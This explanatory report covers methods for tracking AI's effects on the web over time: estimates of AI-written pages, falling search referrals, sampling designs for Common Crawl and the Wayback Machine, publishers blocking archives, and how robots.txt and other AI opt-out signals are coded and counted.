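# Tracking AI's effects on the web over time: methods, findings and who should run the measurements

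## What does it mean to track AI's effect on the web over time?

Tracking AI's effect on the web means measuring the same features of the web in the same way at intervals, and comparing the results with the web before generative AI became common. The usual dividing line is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Since then, language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, have become heavy users of web pages and a source of them. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American research organisation Pew Research Center, estimated that one in ten English-language pages showed significant signs of AI authorship in July 2026. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google sent publishers 40% less traffic over the year to July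 2026, based on data on hundreds of publishers from the audience-measurement company Chartbeat. Judging whether 10% is a lot requires knowing how often the detection software errs and what it would have found in 2021. The fall in referrals can be attributed to AI only after accounting for what else changed over the same year.

### From page to model and back

People and organisations publish pages. Crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, copy them for search engines, archives and companies that build AI. The AI companies train language models on the copies and also send crawlers to look pages up when a user asks a question. The user reads an answer and either follows a link to one of the sources or doesn't. Publishers see the effect in their visitor numbers and income, and some then change what they publish or which crawlers they let in. Crawlers then collect what publishers produce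 next, some of it with a language model's help.

For most of the web's history, publishers and search engines had a loose exchange in which search engines copied pages for free and sent readers in return. As *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a protocol on consent and payment, puts it, "Publishers tolerated crawlers because traffic came back." An AI answer can break this exchange because the reader may have no reason left to click. But chatbots can also become a new way for readers to discover a publisher, as Zhao and Berman (2025) point out in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*. They also set out what a news publisher can do in response: refuse the crawlers, publish more, hire differently, or add pictures and interactive features that a language model cannot easily reproduce. Refusing usually means adding lines to robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner lists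 the pages that named crawlers may fetch, though crawlers comply voluntarily.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, puts the cycle into equations. The central quantity is the extraction rate $e$, the share of a page's value that an AI search engine keeps without sending a visit back. It runs from 0 for a classical search engine to 1 for an engine that answers everything itself. Each publisher has a quality $\theta$ between 0 and 1. A publisher that lets the crawler in earns $r(1-e)\theta$, where $r$ is the income from search visits per unit of quality. A publisher that shuts it out earns $\omega\theta - \kappa$, where $\omega$ is the income per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and $\kappa$ is a fixed cost of closing. So a publisher stays open as long as

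$$r(1-e)\theta \ge \omega\theta - \kappa.$$

Peyronnet assumes that full search traffic pays better than the alternatives ($\kappa < \omega < r$), so with no extraction nobody closes. With $r = 1$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, everyone stays open until the engine keeps 60% of the value, and by 80% every publisher with a quality above one third has closed. The highest-quality publishers close first, because what they can earn elsewhere grows with quality while the cost of closing does not. Those that stay open earn and produce less, and Peyronnet assumes that they also shift toward content that goes stale quickly. Past a certain extraction rate, new pages no longer make up for the old ones that lose their value, and the open part of the web shrinks toward zero.

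That last result is a theorem about a model that rests on strong assumptions. In the model, new content depends entirely on income from search visits, which leaves out everyone who writes for other reasons, and no mechanism covers text written by language models. Still, the model makes clear that someone would have to measure how many visits disappear, who refuses the crawlers, how much people keep publishing, and how good it is.

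### Four families of measurement

Archives cover the copying step. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected copies of public pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly once a month. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), written by Common Crawl staff, puts each snapshot at two to three billion web addresses and describes the collection as the foundation of most open and commercial training datasets. Because Common Crawl both records the web and supplies training data, site owners who want to keep their pages out of training data have a reason to keep them out of the archive too.

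Consent signals show how publishers respond to AI. Researchers collect robots.txt files, page tags and terms of service, and count how many sites refuse each crawler. To estimate the share of published text that is AI-written, researchers run an AI detector on a sample of pages. The detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote or edited each text. Traffic measurements track whether people go from an AI answer to the site. They come from sites' own logs, from companies such as SimilarWeb that estimate visits, and from groups of people who let a researcher record their browsing. No family of measurements covers training directly. Developers seldom publish what they train on, so outsiders mostly infer it from what the archives hold and what the consent signals allow.

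### Why one survey cannot show a trend

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that around six in ten visited a search page with an AI-written summary. One month of data can't show whether that share was higher or lower than the month before, or whether these people clicked on fewer links than they would have in 2022. Measuring a trend requires a repeated survey with a fixed population, a consistent measurement method, a baseline from before ChatGPT and a known denominator, all of which are hard to get on the web.

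Tracking AI's effect on the web over time requires defining which pages to study. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues describe the web as "not an enumerable population at any point in time", so they define their population as the pages in Common Crawl. Each snapshot comes with an index, which lets them draw pages at random with known probabilities from all 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. The definition stays fixed while the pages it covers change. But a snapshot is only a partial sample of the web. Paris and colleagues model it as a draw from an urn whose contents change between draws. A page absent from the next draw may have disappeared from the web, or the crawler may have missed it.

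A measurement tool can become more or less accurate over time even if the tool itself doesn't change. AI detectors do worst on short texts, and in the samples of Visokay and colleagues the share of pages with at least 300 words rose from 49.1% to 54.3% over the period. The same detector would therefore catch a larger share of AI text at 2026 page lengths than at 2019 page lengths, even if writers' habits had not changed. Their statistical model adjusts for page length for this reason. Counts of crawler refusals have a similar weakness, because they depend on a list of crawler names and companies keep launching new crawlers.

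The baseline shows how much an instrument detects when there is almost nothing to find. Visokay and colleagues use the 30 snapshots from before January 2022 as a control. Language models had written so little of the web by then that the researchers count any page the detector flags as an error. The Pew Research Center's detector, Open Pangram, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which Pew attributes to the software misjudging human writing. A baseline is also the one part of the method that nobody can add later, unless someone kept copies. Researchers can run a 2026 detector over archived pages from 2019, but they can't go back and record what people were browsing then.

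A denominator is the set of pages, sites, words or visits that a researcher takes a percentage of. The security company Imperva counted every request to its customers' sites and reported that automated clients made up more than 53% of web traffic in 2025. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, counted only requests for HTML pages and reported 57.5% for June 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable. Joining them into one line would show bots gaining about four points in about a year, but some or all of that gain could come from the change in which requests were counted. Visokay and colleagues state their denominator as pages from which software can extract at least 500 characters of text, which is 58% of what Common Crawl captured.

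### Panels, fresh samples and missing sites

In a panel, researchers measure the same sites or people at each date. For example, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) follows the robots.txt files of one group of popular sites, the "Stable Top 100k", through 15 Common Crawl snapshots from October 2022 to October 2024. In a repeated cross-section, researchers draw a new sample from the same population each time, as the Pew Research Center did when it took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026.

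Fresh samples and panels both capture net change, the difference between one total and the next. Datta, O'Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, explain that only a panel captures gross change, which counts everyone who moved in either direction. Suppose that in one month ten sites in a thousand start to refuse an AI crawler and ten others stop. Fresh samples would show no change beyond sampling noise, while a panel would show that twenty sites switched. But a panel leaves out sites that launch after it starts, so one from 2022 contains none of the sites that people have since built with AI.

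The stock of web pages is everything that exists at one date, and the flow is what is added during a period. The stock in July 2026 includes pages from 2009, which no chatbot could have written. This is why Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in a tenth of all pages but in over a third of the pages with a date after ChatGPT's release. The stock better reflects what readers come across, while the flow better shows where the web is heading. After a sudden change in how people write, the flow changes first and the stock follows slowly, so correct measurements of the two can seem to contradict each other.

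The effect of missing data depends on why it is missing. If a crawler misses some sites because their servers happened to be down that day, the researcher loses only precision. If it visits obscure sites less often, a researcher who knows how obscure each site is can give more weight to the obscure sites it did reach. The serious problem is data missing not at random, where the reason for the gap is related to the quantity under study. The standard example on the web is a survey that uses a crawler's own records to study sites that refuse crawlers.

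Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured the size of this error in Slovakia. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler rarely appear in domain lists built from its snapshots. Lawenda compared one such list with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the national registry, which holds every .sk domain. On the list, 2.94% of reachable sites opted out of AI training, against 4.30% in the registry sample, so the list understates the opt-out rate by about a third. Blocking of Common Crawl is fairly certain to be the cause, because sites on and off the list opted out at similar rates once Lawenda set aside refusals that name its crawler. Of the five countries in the study, only Slovakia publishes a registry list that allows this check, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown. The gap may also change over time. If more sites block Common Crawl each year,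 a series built on its lists will understate the growth in refusals as well as their level.

### Describing, attributing, forecasting

People use these series in three ways, which need different kinds of evidence. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) distinguishes description, which summarises the data, from prediction, which maps known inputs to an unknown output, and counterfactual prediction, which estimates what would have happened if the world had been different. Attributing a change to AI requires counterfactual prediction.

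Figures in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, are a good example of why a change in web traffic should be distinguished from AI's effect on it. US visits to top news sites peaked at about 68 million in November 2024 and had fallen to 47.6 million by August 2026. These figures describe the decline, but they are a poor measure of AI's effect because November 2024 was the month of a US presidential election, and some of that audience would have left anyway. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that visits from people who go straight to a publisher or search for it by name have been collapsing for some time, that AI is not the root cause, and that audiences are part of the explanation. If readers never search, AI summaries on results pages can reduce their visits only indirectly, if at all.

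In the notation of *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026), a causal analysis aims at

$$\tau = E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

For the web, $Y(1)$ could be a site's visits in a month when search engines show AI answers, and $Y(0)$ its visits in that same month if they had not shown them. Nobody can observe both, so researchers have to estimate the missing one and justify the estimate.

Zhao and Berman show how this works for a narrower question, whether refusing AI crawlers reduces a publisher's visits. They use archived robots.txt files to date each publisher's first refusal, then compare the change in its visits after that date with the change over the same period at publishers that had not refused, or had not yet done so. This difference-in-differences design is valid only if visits to the two groups would have moved in parallel without the refusals. They also stop the main analysis before May 2024,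 when Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In August, Google expanded them substantially and released a core update to its search algorithm. A fall in visits that autumn could have come from either change, and a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate their effects.

Forecasting depends less on identifying causes than on the future resembling the past, which it often doesn't. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. Extending the earlier trend from January 2025 would have given a forecast more than five points too low. A useful forecast relies on a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest. For a shortage of training text, refusals by publishers are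 a natural candidate. Even a good indicator doesn't establish which remedy would work. Hernán and colleagues point out that an earlier hospital stay helps predict which heart patients will die, but nobody would propose keeping patients out of hospital to save lives. Likewise, a rise in refusals could accurately predict a shortage even if the right remedy were to address the loss of income that led publishers to refuse.

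## What do web archives record, and what do they miss?

Researchers can't rebuild a pre-ChatGPT baseline by revisiting pages today, because many are gone. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a study of 27.3 million web addresses from as far back as 1996, about 65% of which no longer worked in 2023.

Researchers take most of their archived copies from Common Crawl, the Wayback Machine and HTTP Archive. The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit library Internet Archive, keeps dated versions of individual pages that anyone can look up. HTTP Archive, a volunteer-led project, loads millions of sites in a real browser every month and logs what the browser receives. None of the three holds a random sample of the web.

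### How each archive chooses its pages

| | Common Crawl | Wayback Machine | HTTP Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2008 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Which pages get in | The crawler follows links and takes more pages from well-connected domains | Many separate crawls, plus pages that users submit | Sites with enough visitors who use the Chrome browser |
| Schedule | A snapshot roughly every month | Continuous, with anything from one copy of a page to hundreds of thousands | A test of each site every month |
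| What it stores | Page code and text, an index of addresses, a graph of links between domains | Page code, images, scripts and style files, each with its capture date | Every request and response while the page loads |
| Main gaps | Logins, paywalls, sites that refuse the crawler, text that scripts load later | Sites that refuse the crawler, most versions of little-known pages | Little-visited sites and nearly all inner pages |

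Common Crawl's snapshots are too large for most researchers to process in full. In *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, Thompson (2024) puts one snapshot at about 75 terabytes and its index at under 200 gigabytes. Researchers therefore work from the index and download only the pages they need. Common Crawl divides each snapshot into 100 segments, and Thompson compared each segment with the whole snapshot to find the most similar ones. A researcher with a small budget can study those segments instead of the whole snapshot.

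The crawler reaches only what a site shows to an anonymous visitor. Visokay and colleagues note that it misses pages behind logins, content inside apps, and sites that block crawlers. These gaps exclude many large social media platforms, even where anyone can read the posts. Common Crawl also changed its crawling policy between 2019 and 2026 to keep out link spam, and the number of domains in its link graph varied considerably between snapshots.

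Archives save some pages without their text, because many sites now send a nearly empty page that scripts fill in once a browser opens it. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) note in *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* that an archived Twitter page is often a skeleton, because the posts load separately and the archive may not have captured them. A count of archived pages would include such a copy even though it has almost no text to analyze.

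The Wayback Machine captures some pages far more often than others. Garg and colleagues found 590,889 captures of the example.com home page between January 2002 and April 2023, while about 22% of the 27.3 million addresses in their final sample had only one. Crawlers find well-linked pages more often, users submit pages from sites they know, and archivists sometimes prioritize material that is about to vanish. The service also works best for people reading one page at a time. According to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*, the Archive limits bulk downloads and blocks them entirely for some sites' material. People outside the Internet Archive can't download a snapshot of the Wayback Machine the way anyone can download one from Common Crawl.

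HTTP Archive takes its list of sites from a public Google dataset on the sites that Chrome users visit. It loads each site's home page and usually one inner page in a browser that runs the scripts, so it records what a visitor would receive. This makes it useful for questions about sites, such as how many publish a rule against a particular AI crawler. It is a poor source for estimating the share of text that AI has written, since it tests only one or two pages per site. If AI answers take away most of a site's readers, the site may also fall below Google's threshold and leave the list, so a study of the remaining sites would miss some of those that lost the most.

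### Drawing a random sample from a crawl's index

The simplest way to sample from an index is to give every page the same chance of being selected, as Bestvater and colleagues did. Groups that are rare in the snapshot are then rare in the sample too. The most central domains hold about 4% of the pages with enough text to analyse, so 10,000 draws would yield roughly 420 pages from them. Dividing those by language or type of domain would leave too few to compare.

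Visokay and colleagues avoid this by sampling domains first and then pages. They rank the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains linking to a site, and divide the ranking into six strata. The top stratum is the highest 0.001% of domains (about 900), and the lowest is the bottom 90%. They define strata by percentage because the link graph changes size, so a fixed cutoff such as "the first 1,000 domains" would cover a different share of the web in each snapshot.

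They draw 20,000 domains per snapshot from these strata. To set each stratum's allocation, they average its share of pages and its share of PageRank, then allocate draws by the square root of that average, with at least 700 draws per stratum. Drawing in proportion to the number of domains would take nine in ten from the bottom stratum, while drawing in proportion to PageRank would let the few hundred domains at the top crowd out small sites. The top stratum has fewer domains than its allocation, so they take all of them and give the unused draws to the other five.

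In the second stage they pick pages at random within each chosen domain. The probability that page $i$ enters the sample is then

$$\pi_i = \frac{n_j}{N_j}\times\frac{m_d}{M_d},$$

where $n_j$ of the $N_j$ domains in stratum $j$ enter the sample, and $m_d$ of the $M_d$ pages on domain $d$. Take an invented case in which a stratum has 40 million domains and the researchers draw 4,000, so each has a chance of 1 in 10,000. If they then take 10 of the 40 pages on one of these domains, each page has a chance of 1 in 40,000 and stands for 40,000 pages. This weight undoes the deliberate oversampling of central domains, which would otherwise pull the overall result towards whatever is typical of large, well-known sites.

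The design gives two estimates from the same sample. Weighting by number of pages describes the contents of the crawlable web, while weighting by PageRank approximates what someone who followed links at random would see. The two weightings differ greatly because the top stratum holds 4.2% of the pages and 30.2% of the PageRank.

Two-stage sampling reduces precision. Pages from the same domain tend to resemble each other, perhaps because one editor or template produced them all, so 72,000 pages in such a sample carry less information than 72,000 unrelated ones. The sampling probabilities also cover only pages in the snapshot, so weighting can't correct for pages that Common Crawl never fetched.

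### Sampling the Wayback Machine

The Wayback Machine's index held 1.75 trillion lines in August 2021, one for each capture. The lines are in order of web address, so researchers cannot simply retrieve a list of pages from 2014, and the archive has no snapshots of the web as a whole to sample from. Garg and colleagues built a sample covering 1996 to 2021 in a series of steps, most of which correct a distortion caused by an earlier step or by the archive itself.

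1. They began with a lookup file that contains every 6,000th line of the index, 292 million lines in all. This made the job feasible but favoured pages with many captures. A page with $m$ captures has a chance of about $m/6000$ of appearing in the file, up to a certainty at 6,000. A page with 600 captures therefore had a 10% chance and a page with six had a 0.1% chance.

2. They removed malformed addresses and duplicates, such as copies of one page that differ only in the code a site adds to track a visit. Otherwise some pages would have counted several times.

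3. They filtered by file type, because the index also lists images, scripts and style files. They first kept addresses whose endings suggested a web page. They then set aside more than 110 million from a few heavily archived domains such as twitter.com, and looked up the recorded type of the remaining 107 million. About 92 million turned out to be pages.

4. They grouped these pages by the year of their first capture and aimed for a million in each year. The Archive's capacity has grown enormously, so without yearly targets the recent web would have swamped the 1990s.

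5. They used the depth of each address, meaning whether it leads to a site's home page or to a page further inside, to fill out the early years. They shortened deep addresses to the home page of the same site, looked up about 20 million of these, and kept the ones that the Archive had first captured between 1996 and 2002. This roughly doubled the early samples, although they still had to merge 1996 to 2000 into one group.

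6. They evened out the number of pages per domain. In each yearly sample nearly 70% of domains had a single address, and in years with more than 900,000 domains the researchers dropped 90% of these. They then thinned out the large domains with a logarithmic rule.

For a domain with $N$ addresses in a given year, the rule keeps

$$\min\bigl(N,\ \mathrm{round}(K\log N + C)\bigr)$$

of them. Garg and colleagues set $C$ to 1 and chose $K$ between 1 and 5 for each year, so that every year ended up with about a million addresses. With $K = 2$ and natural logarithms, a domain with 1,000 addresses keeps 15 and a domain with a million keeps 29. Google fell from 1.8 million addresses to 459. Yahoo, eighth before the thinning, came first with 489, probably because the rule works year by year and so favours domains with a long history.

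Garg and colleagues name a fourth dimension besides time, file type and depth: the top-level domain, the ending of an address such as .com or .gov. They set no quota for it and balance individual domains instead, so the proportions of .gov and .com in this sample may not match those of the web or even of the archive.

They write that an unbiased collection of web pages probably doesn't exist, and that researchers should decide which biases to reduce. Their choices suit their own question, how long a web page lasts, but carry over less well to AI-written text. Dropping most single-page domains removes little-known sites, and Visokay and colleagues found most of the growth in AI text on the least-connected sites. Because home pages were added to the early years, comparing 1999 with 2019 also partly means comparing home pages with inner pages.

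Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, adapted the method to study pages new since 2022. They started from a May 2025 version of the lookup file, aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, and left out addresses more than three levels deep. They also shuffled each month's list, because the file is sorted by address and reading from the top would give a biased sample.

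The main text of their paper mentions logarithmic thinning of large domains, but the appendix explains that they replaced it with a strict limit of one address per host. If the appendix is right, as its greater detail suggests, a platform with a million pages counts the same as a site with five, and the result is closer to a share of sites than a share of pages. The sample also differs noticeably from the uniform random draw of archived pages that the main text describes, because the lookup file still favours pages with many captures.

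### When did a page appear?

Measuring new pages, rather than all existing pages, requires knowing when each page appeared, and most pages carry no reliable date. Bestvater and colleagues found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of the pages in each of their samples, and they warn that these pages are not a random subset. News articles and blog posts usually have a date, but price lists and contact pages seldom do. Estimates based on dated pages therefore apply only to the kinds of site that date their pages.

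Wayback studies instead date a page by its first capture, which Garg and colleagues treat as a reasonable stand-in for the date of creation. But a page can exist for years before the Archive finds it, so the first capture shows only that the page existed by that date. Often there is no capture at all. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of a dataset for training image models, looked up the addresses of one million images and found a Wayback date for 22.7% of them. Coverage is probably worse for images than for pages, but the result shows that the archive may cover only a small share of an arbitrary list of addresses.

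Late discovery makes the measured share of AI text among new pages too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI wrote 40% of the pages published in some month, and that a fifth of the pages first captured that month date from before ChatGPT. A researcher would measure 32%, because the older pages contain no AI text. If the Archive started to crawl many old sites the next month, the measured share would fall even if nobody had changed how they write. Dolezal and colleagues also download the oldest copy of each page. This suits a study of newly published text, but it can't detect that someone rewrote a 2022 page with a chatbot in 2025.

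Many servers send a "Last-Modified" header, which can help to date a page by giving the time the file last changed. The Wayback Machine's first copy of example.com dates from 20 January 2002, and its header gives 8 January, so the page existed at least twelve days before the Archive captured it. Thompson added these headers to Common Crawl's index, which makes it possible to study change over time from a single snapshot. But many sites build each page afresh for every visitor and send the current time or no date at all, and correcting a typo can make an old article look new.

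Using several dates is safer than relying on one. If a page's own date, the date in its header and its first capture all fall within a few weeks of each other, a researcher can be fairly confident of when the page was published. If the page gives 2025 and the first capture is from 2017, someone has probably updated an old page and changed the date, a common practice among sites that compete for search traffic.

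### Sites that shut the archives out

Since 2025, some of the largest sources of public text have started blocking the Wayback Machine as well as AI companies. In August 2025, Reddit blocked it from almost everything except the home page, and Lozo (2026) reports that Reddit's reasons were similar to those of news publishers. In late 2025, the New York Times imposed a "hard block", meaning its servers reject the Internet Archive's crawlers.

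In January 2026 two reporters at Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism based at Harvard, searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites in a database by the journalist Ben Welsh. They found that 241 sites, about a fifth, disallowed at least one crawler linked to the Internet Archive. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the number was 382 by May. Of those 382 sites, 342 were local outlets and 93% were in the United States. heise online's *Fighting AI training* notes that the list included European media but none from Germany.

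The rise from 241 to 382, or 59% in four months, may partly reflect a change in how the reporters counted. In May they searched for a longer list of crawler names, after confirming that one called Heritrix belongs to the Archive. They also added sites they found by checking robots.txt files themselves. A site that had refused Heritrix for years could therefore appear for the first time in May. Refusals almost certainly increased, since several large newspaper chains appear on the May list, but nobody can tell from these numbers by how much.

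Both counts also depend on a small number of owners. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of the sites in the January count, and many of those in the May count belong to five of the seven largest local news publishers in the country. A decision by one owner can add dozens of sites at once, so treating the sites as independent would greatly overstate how much evidence they provide about what publishers in general think.

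A refusal in robots.txt doesn't always keep the Archive out. Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, told Nieman Lab that the Archive doesn't use one of the crawler names on the reporters' list. The reporters kept the name because publishers refuse it believing it belongs to the Archive. A publisher that names only this crawler has shown that it wants to keep the Archive out, but hasn't blocked it. A publisher can also block a crawler at its servers without adding a line to robots.txt, and a search of those files would miss this.

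### The publishers' reasons and the Archive's reply

Publishers worry that AI companies will collect articles from the Wayback Machine that they can't get from the publishers' own sites. Robert Hahn, who heads business affairs and licensing at the Guardian, is most concerned about the Internet Archive's API, which lets programs request data in bulk. He called it "an obvious place" for AI companies "to plug their own machines into", and considers the public Wayback Machine less risky because its data is less structured, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. The Guardian negotiated limits with the Archive instead of imposing a hard block. In Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), Hahn describes the Archive as a good citizen and the problem as one of unintended consequences.

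The Financial Times blocks every bot that tries to collect its paywalled articles, including bots from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Internet Archive. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, argues that anything in the Wayback Machine will end up with the big AI companies and everyone building a smaller system.

Graham answered in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that these concerns are "understandable, but unfounded". The Internet Archive limits request rates, filters and monitors traffic, and responds to new scraping patterns as they emerge. Its terms of use allow only scholarship and research. The Archive also says on its help page about the dispute that no publisher has been able to show that an AI company took its articles this way. Deck, one of the two reporters, said many publishers acted in advance, out of fear.

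The lack of public proof that news articles are copied from the Archive is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because publishers can't see who reads their articles on the Archive's servers. Only the Archive's own logs could show such copying. The Archive has mentioned new scraping patterns, which implies that people do try. The evidence supports only the claims that the Archive takes precautions and that nobody has publicly demonstrated a leak of news articles. The digital-rights group EFF argues that blocking the Archive would be the wrong response in any case, because the Archive builds no commercial AI systems and blocking it would harm the historical record.

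That loss is easier to establish. A 2024 Pew Research Center study found that 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later, and the Archive's analysis found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's sample from across the decade. If a newspaper blocks the Archive in 2026 and redesigns its site in 2030, a later researcher may have no way to find out what it published in between. Graham also cites the writer Mike Masnick's warning that the surviving record would be biased against quality journalism. Samples of archived pages used to measure AI text would then gradually lose professional newsrooms while keeping sites whose owners don't block archiving.

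The extent of blocking beyond news is harder to establish. The 4.30% opt-out rate in Lawenda's Slovak registry sample suggests that ordinary sites refuse much less often than news sites do, although opting out of training is different from refusing an archive. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps a separate count of news sites that refuse Common Crawl. Such counts cover only declared refusals, but a crawler can also run into a login page, a test that only a browser passes, or an error message that a real visitor would never see. Dead pages and overloaded servers also produce errors, so a failed request alone doesn't show that a site is blocking anyone.

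### How much could the missing pages change the answer?

A researcher who doesn't know what the missing pages contain can still work out the limits of what they could do to a result. Take an invented month in which a crawler fails to fetch 30% of the pages on its list, and AI wrote 35% of the pages that it does fetch. Let $b$ be the missing share, $a$ the AI share among the fetched pages and $x$ the unknown AI share among the missing ones. The true share is

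$$s = (1-b)\,a + b\,x.$$

If AI wrote none of the missing pages, $x = 0$ and $s = 0.7 \times 0.35 = 24.5\%$. If it wrote all of them, $x = 1$ and $s = 24.5\% + 30\% = 54.5\%$. The true share is therefore between 24.5% and 54.5%, and the width of that range, 30 points, equals the share of pages that are missing. A larger sample of the pages the crawler can reach would not narrow the range.

These are the widest possible limits, and assumptions can tighten them. If a researcher assumes that AI wrote between 5% and 50% of the missing pages, the range shrinks to between 26% and 39.5%. Support for any such assumption has to come from outside the crawl. The missing pages may include newspapers with paid reporters and so contain less AI text than average, but they may also include social media, where the share might be anything.

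Missing pages make trends more uncertain than levels. Suppose the missing share grows from 20% to 30% over a year while the measured AI share stays at 35%. The possible range for the true share widens from 28–48% to 24.5–54.5%, so the true share could have risen by as much as 26.5 points or fallen by as much as 23.5. A study that repeats its crawl every month should therefore also publish how many requests failed each month and why.

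Checking a modest sample of the missing pages by hand can narrow the range a great deal, because many blocks that stop crawlers leave pages open to people. In the invented example, a researcher could open 200 randomly chosen missing pages in an ordinary browser. If AI had written 40 of them, $x$ would be about 20%, give or take 5.5 points. The estimate for all pages would then be 30.5%, and the uncertainty about the missing pages would add only about 1.7 points in either direction.

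It is hard to sample the pages an archive missed, because its index lists only what the crawler captured. A national registry like Slovakia's can supply a list of sites, and an earlier snapshot can supply a list of pages, although it omits anything published since.

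## How is publishers' permission for AI use tracked?

Most studies of permission count the rules in old robots.txt files, which web archives store along with old pages. These rules are easy to count because every site that has a robots.txt file keeps it at the same path, and software can read it. But one file can set a different rule for each crawler, and site owners can also refuse AI companies in places that many of these studies don't check.

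### Coding a robots.txt file

Here is a short invented example:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: PerplexityBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow:
```

Each block of a robots.txt file names one or more crawlers, then lists the parts of the site they should not visit. A single slash stands for the whole site, while an empty "Disallow" line blocks nothing. An asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, while CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, PerplexityBot to the AI search company Perplexity, and Googlebot to Google's search engine.

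Researchers code the file once for each crawler they care about. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a team from the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago used four categories: no robots.txt, no restrictions, partially disallowed and fully disallowed. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, used a finer scale with seven steps:

1. no file
2. a file that closes nothing
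3. a file with only a sitemap, which lists pages to help search engines
4. a sitemap and a request to crawl slowly
5. closed search pages
6. closed directories
7. a fully closed site

The example file gets these codes:

| Crawler | Rule that applies | Four categories | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, CCBot | Whole site closed | Fully disallowed | 7 |
| PerplexityBot | One directory closed | Partially disallowed | 6 |
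| ClaudeBot (not named) | General rule, search pages closed | Partially disallowed | 5 |
| Googlebot | Nothing closed | No restrictions | 2 |

To count sites, researchers must also decide which codes make a site a refuser. The San Diego team counted a site if its file named at least one of 24 AI crawlers and barred it from the whole site. The example site is included under this definition, but a count of sites that refuse ClaudeBot, the crawler of the AI company Anthropic, would leave it out. The team ignored rules under the asterisk, because blocking every crawler doesn't show a publisher's view on AI in particular. Fewer than 2% of the sites it studied had a rule blocking every crawler.

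Site owners also make mistakes in robots.txt. Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, found 74 files that said "Disallow: *" where the owner needed "Disallow: /". Weather.com made this mistake in its rule for GPTBot, and at least one common robots.txt parser treats the line as allowing everything. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic doesn't recognise as its own, but didn't refuse its crawler ClaudeBot. The owners of these sites clearly want to refuse Anthropic, but ClaudeBot could obey their files and still copy everything.

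Publishers react sooner to crawlers that a company has announced. Cui and colleagues found that sites that added GPTBot did so a median of 27 days after its release, while sites that added "anthropic-ai", which had no official documentation, took a median of 209 days. A rise in refusals therefore depends partly on when companies publish the names of their crawlers.

### Other ways to refuse

A publisher can also refuse AI use in its terms of service, in separate files, in page code or inside an image. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, which tracks 504 publishers, counts at least ten technical mechanisms. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, looked for some of them on the million sites that Chrome users visit most. Lawenda looked for some on 3.4 million sites under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic,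 Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

| Signal | Where the publisher puts it | What it can express | How common it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | A page of legal text | Any condition the owner can put into words | Under 0.1% of sites in each of five countries opt out this way (Lawenda) |
| TDMRep (TDM Reservation Protocol) | A file, a server header or a page tag | That the owner reserves the right to text and data mining | 9 publishers have the file (IPTC) |
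| ai.txt | A file | Whether AI developers may train on the site's content | 3 publishers (IPTC) |
| RSL licence | A line in robots.txt that links to a licence | Licence terms that software can read | 2 publishers (IPTC) |
| Content-Signal | A line in robots.txt | Yes or no to search, to AI answers and to AI training | 81% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 75% on the Slovak one (Lawenda) |
| noai and noimageai | A page tag or a server header | No AI training on the page or its images | Under 0.2% of the top million sites (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) |

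Including newer signals such as TDMRep hardly changes the number of large publishers found to opt out, because eight of the nine with a TDMRep file also refuse at least one AI crawler in robots.txt. On the Czech and Slovak lists, however, checking only for crawlers' names would miss most of the opt-outs.

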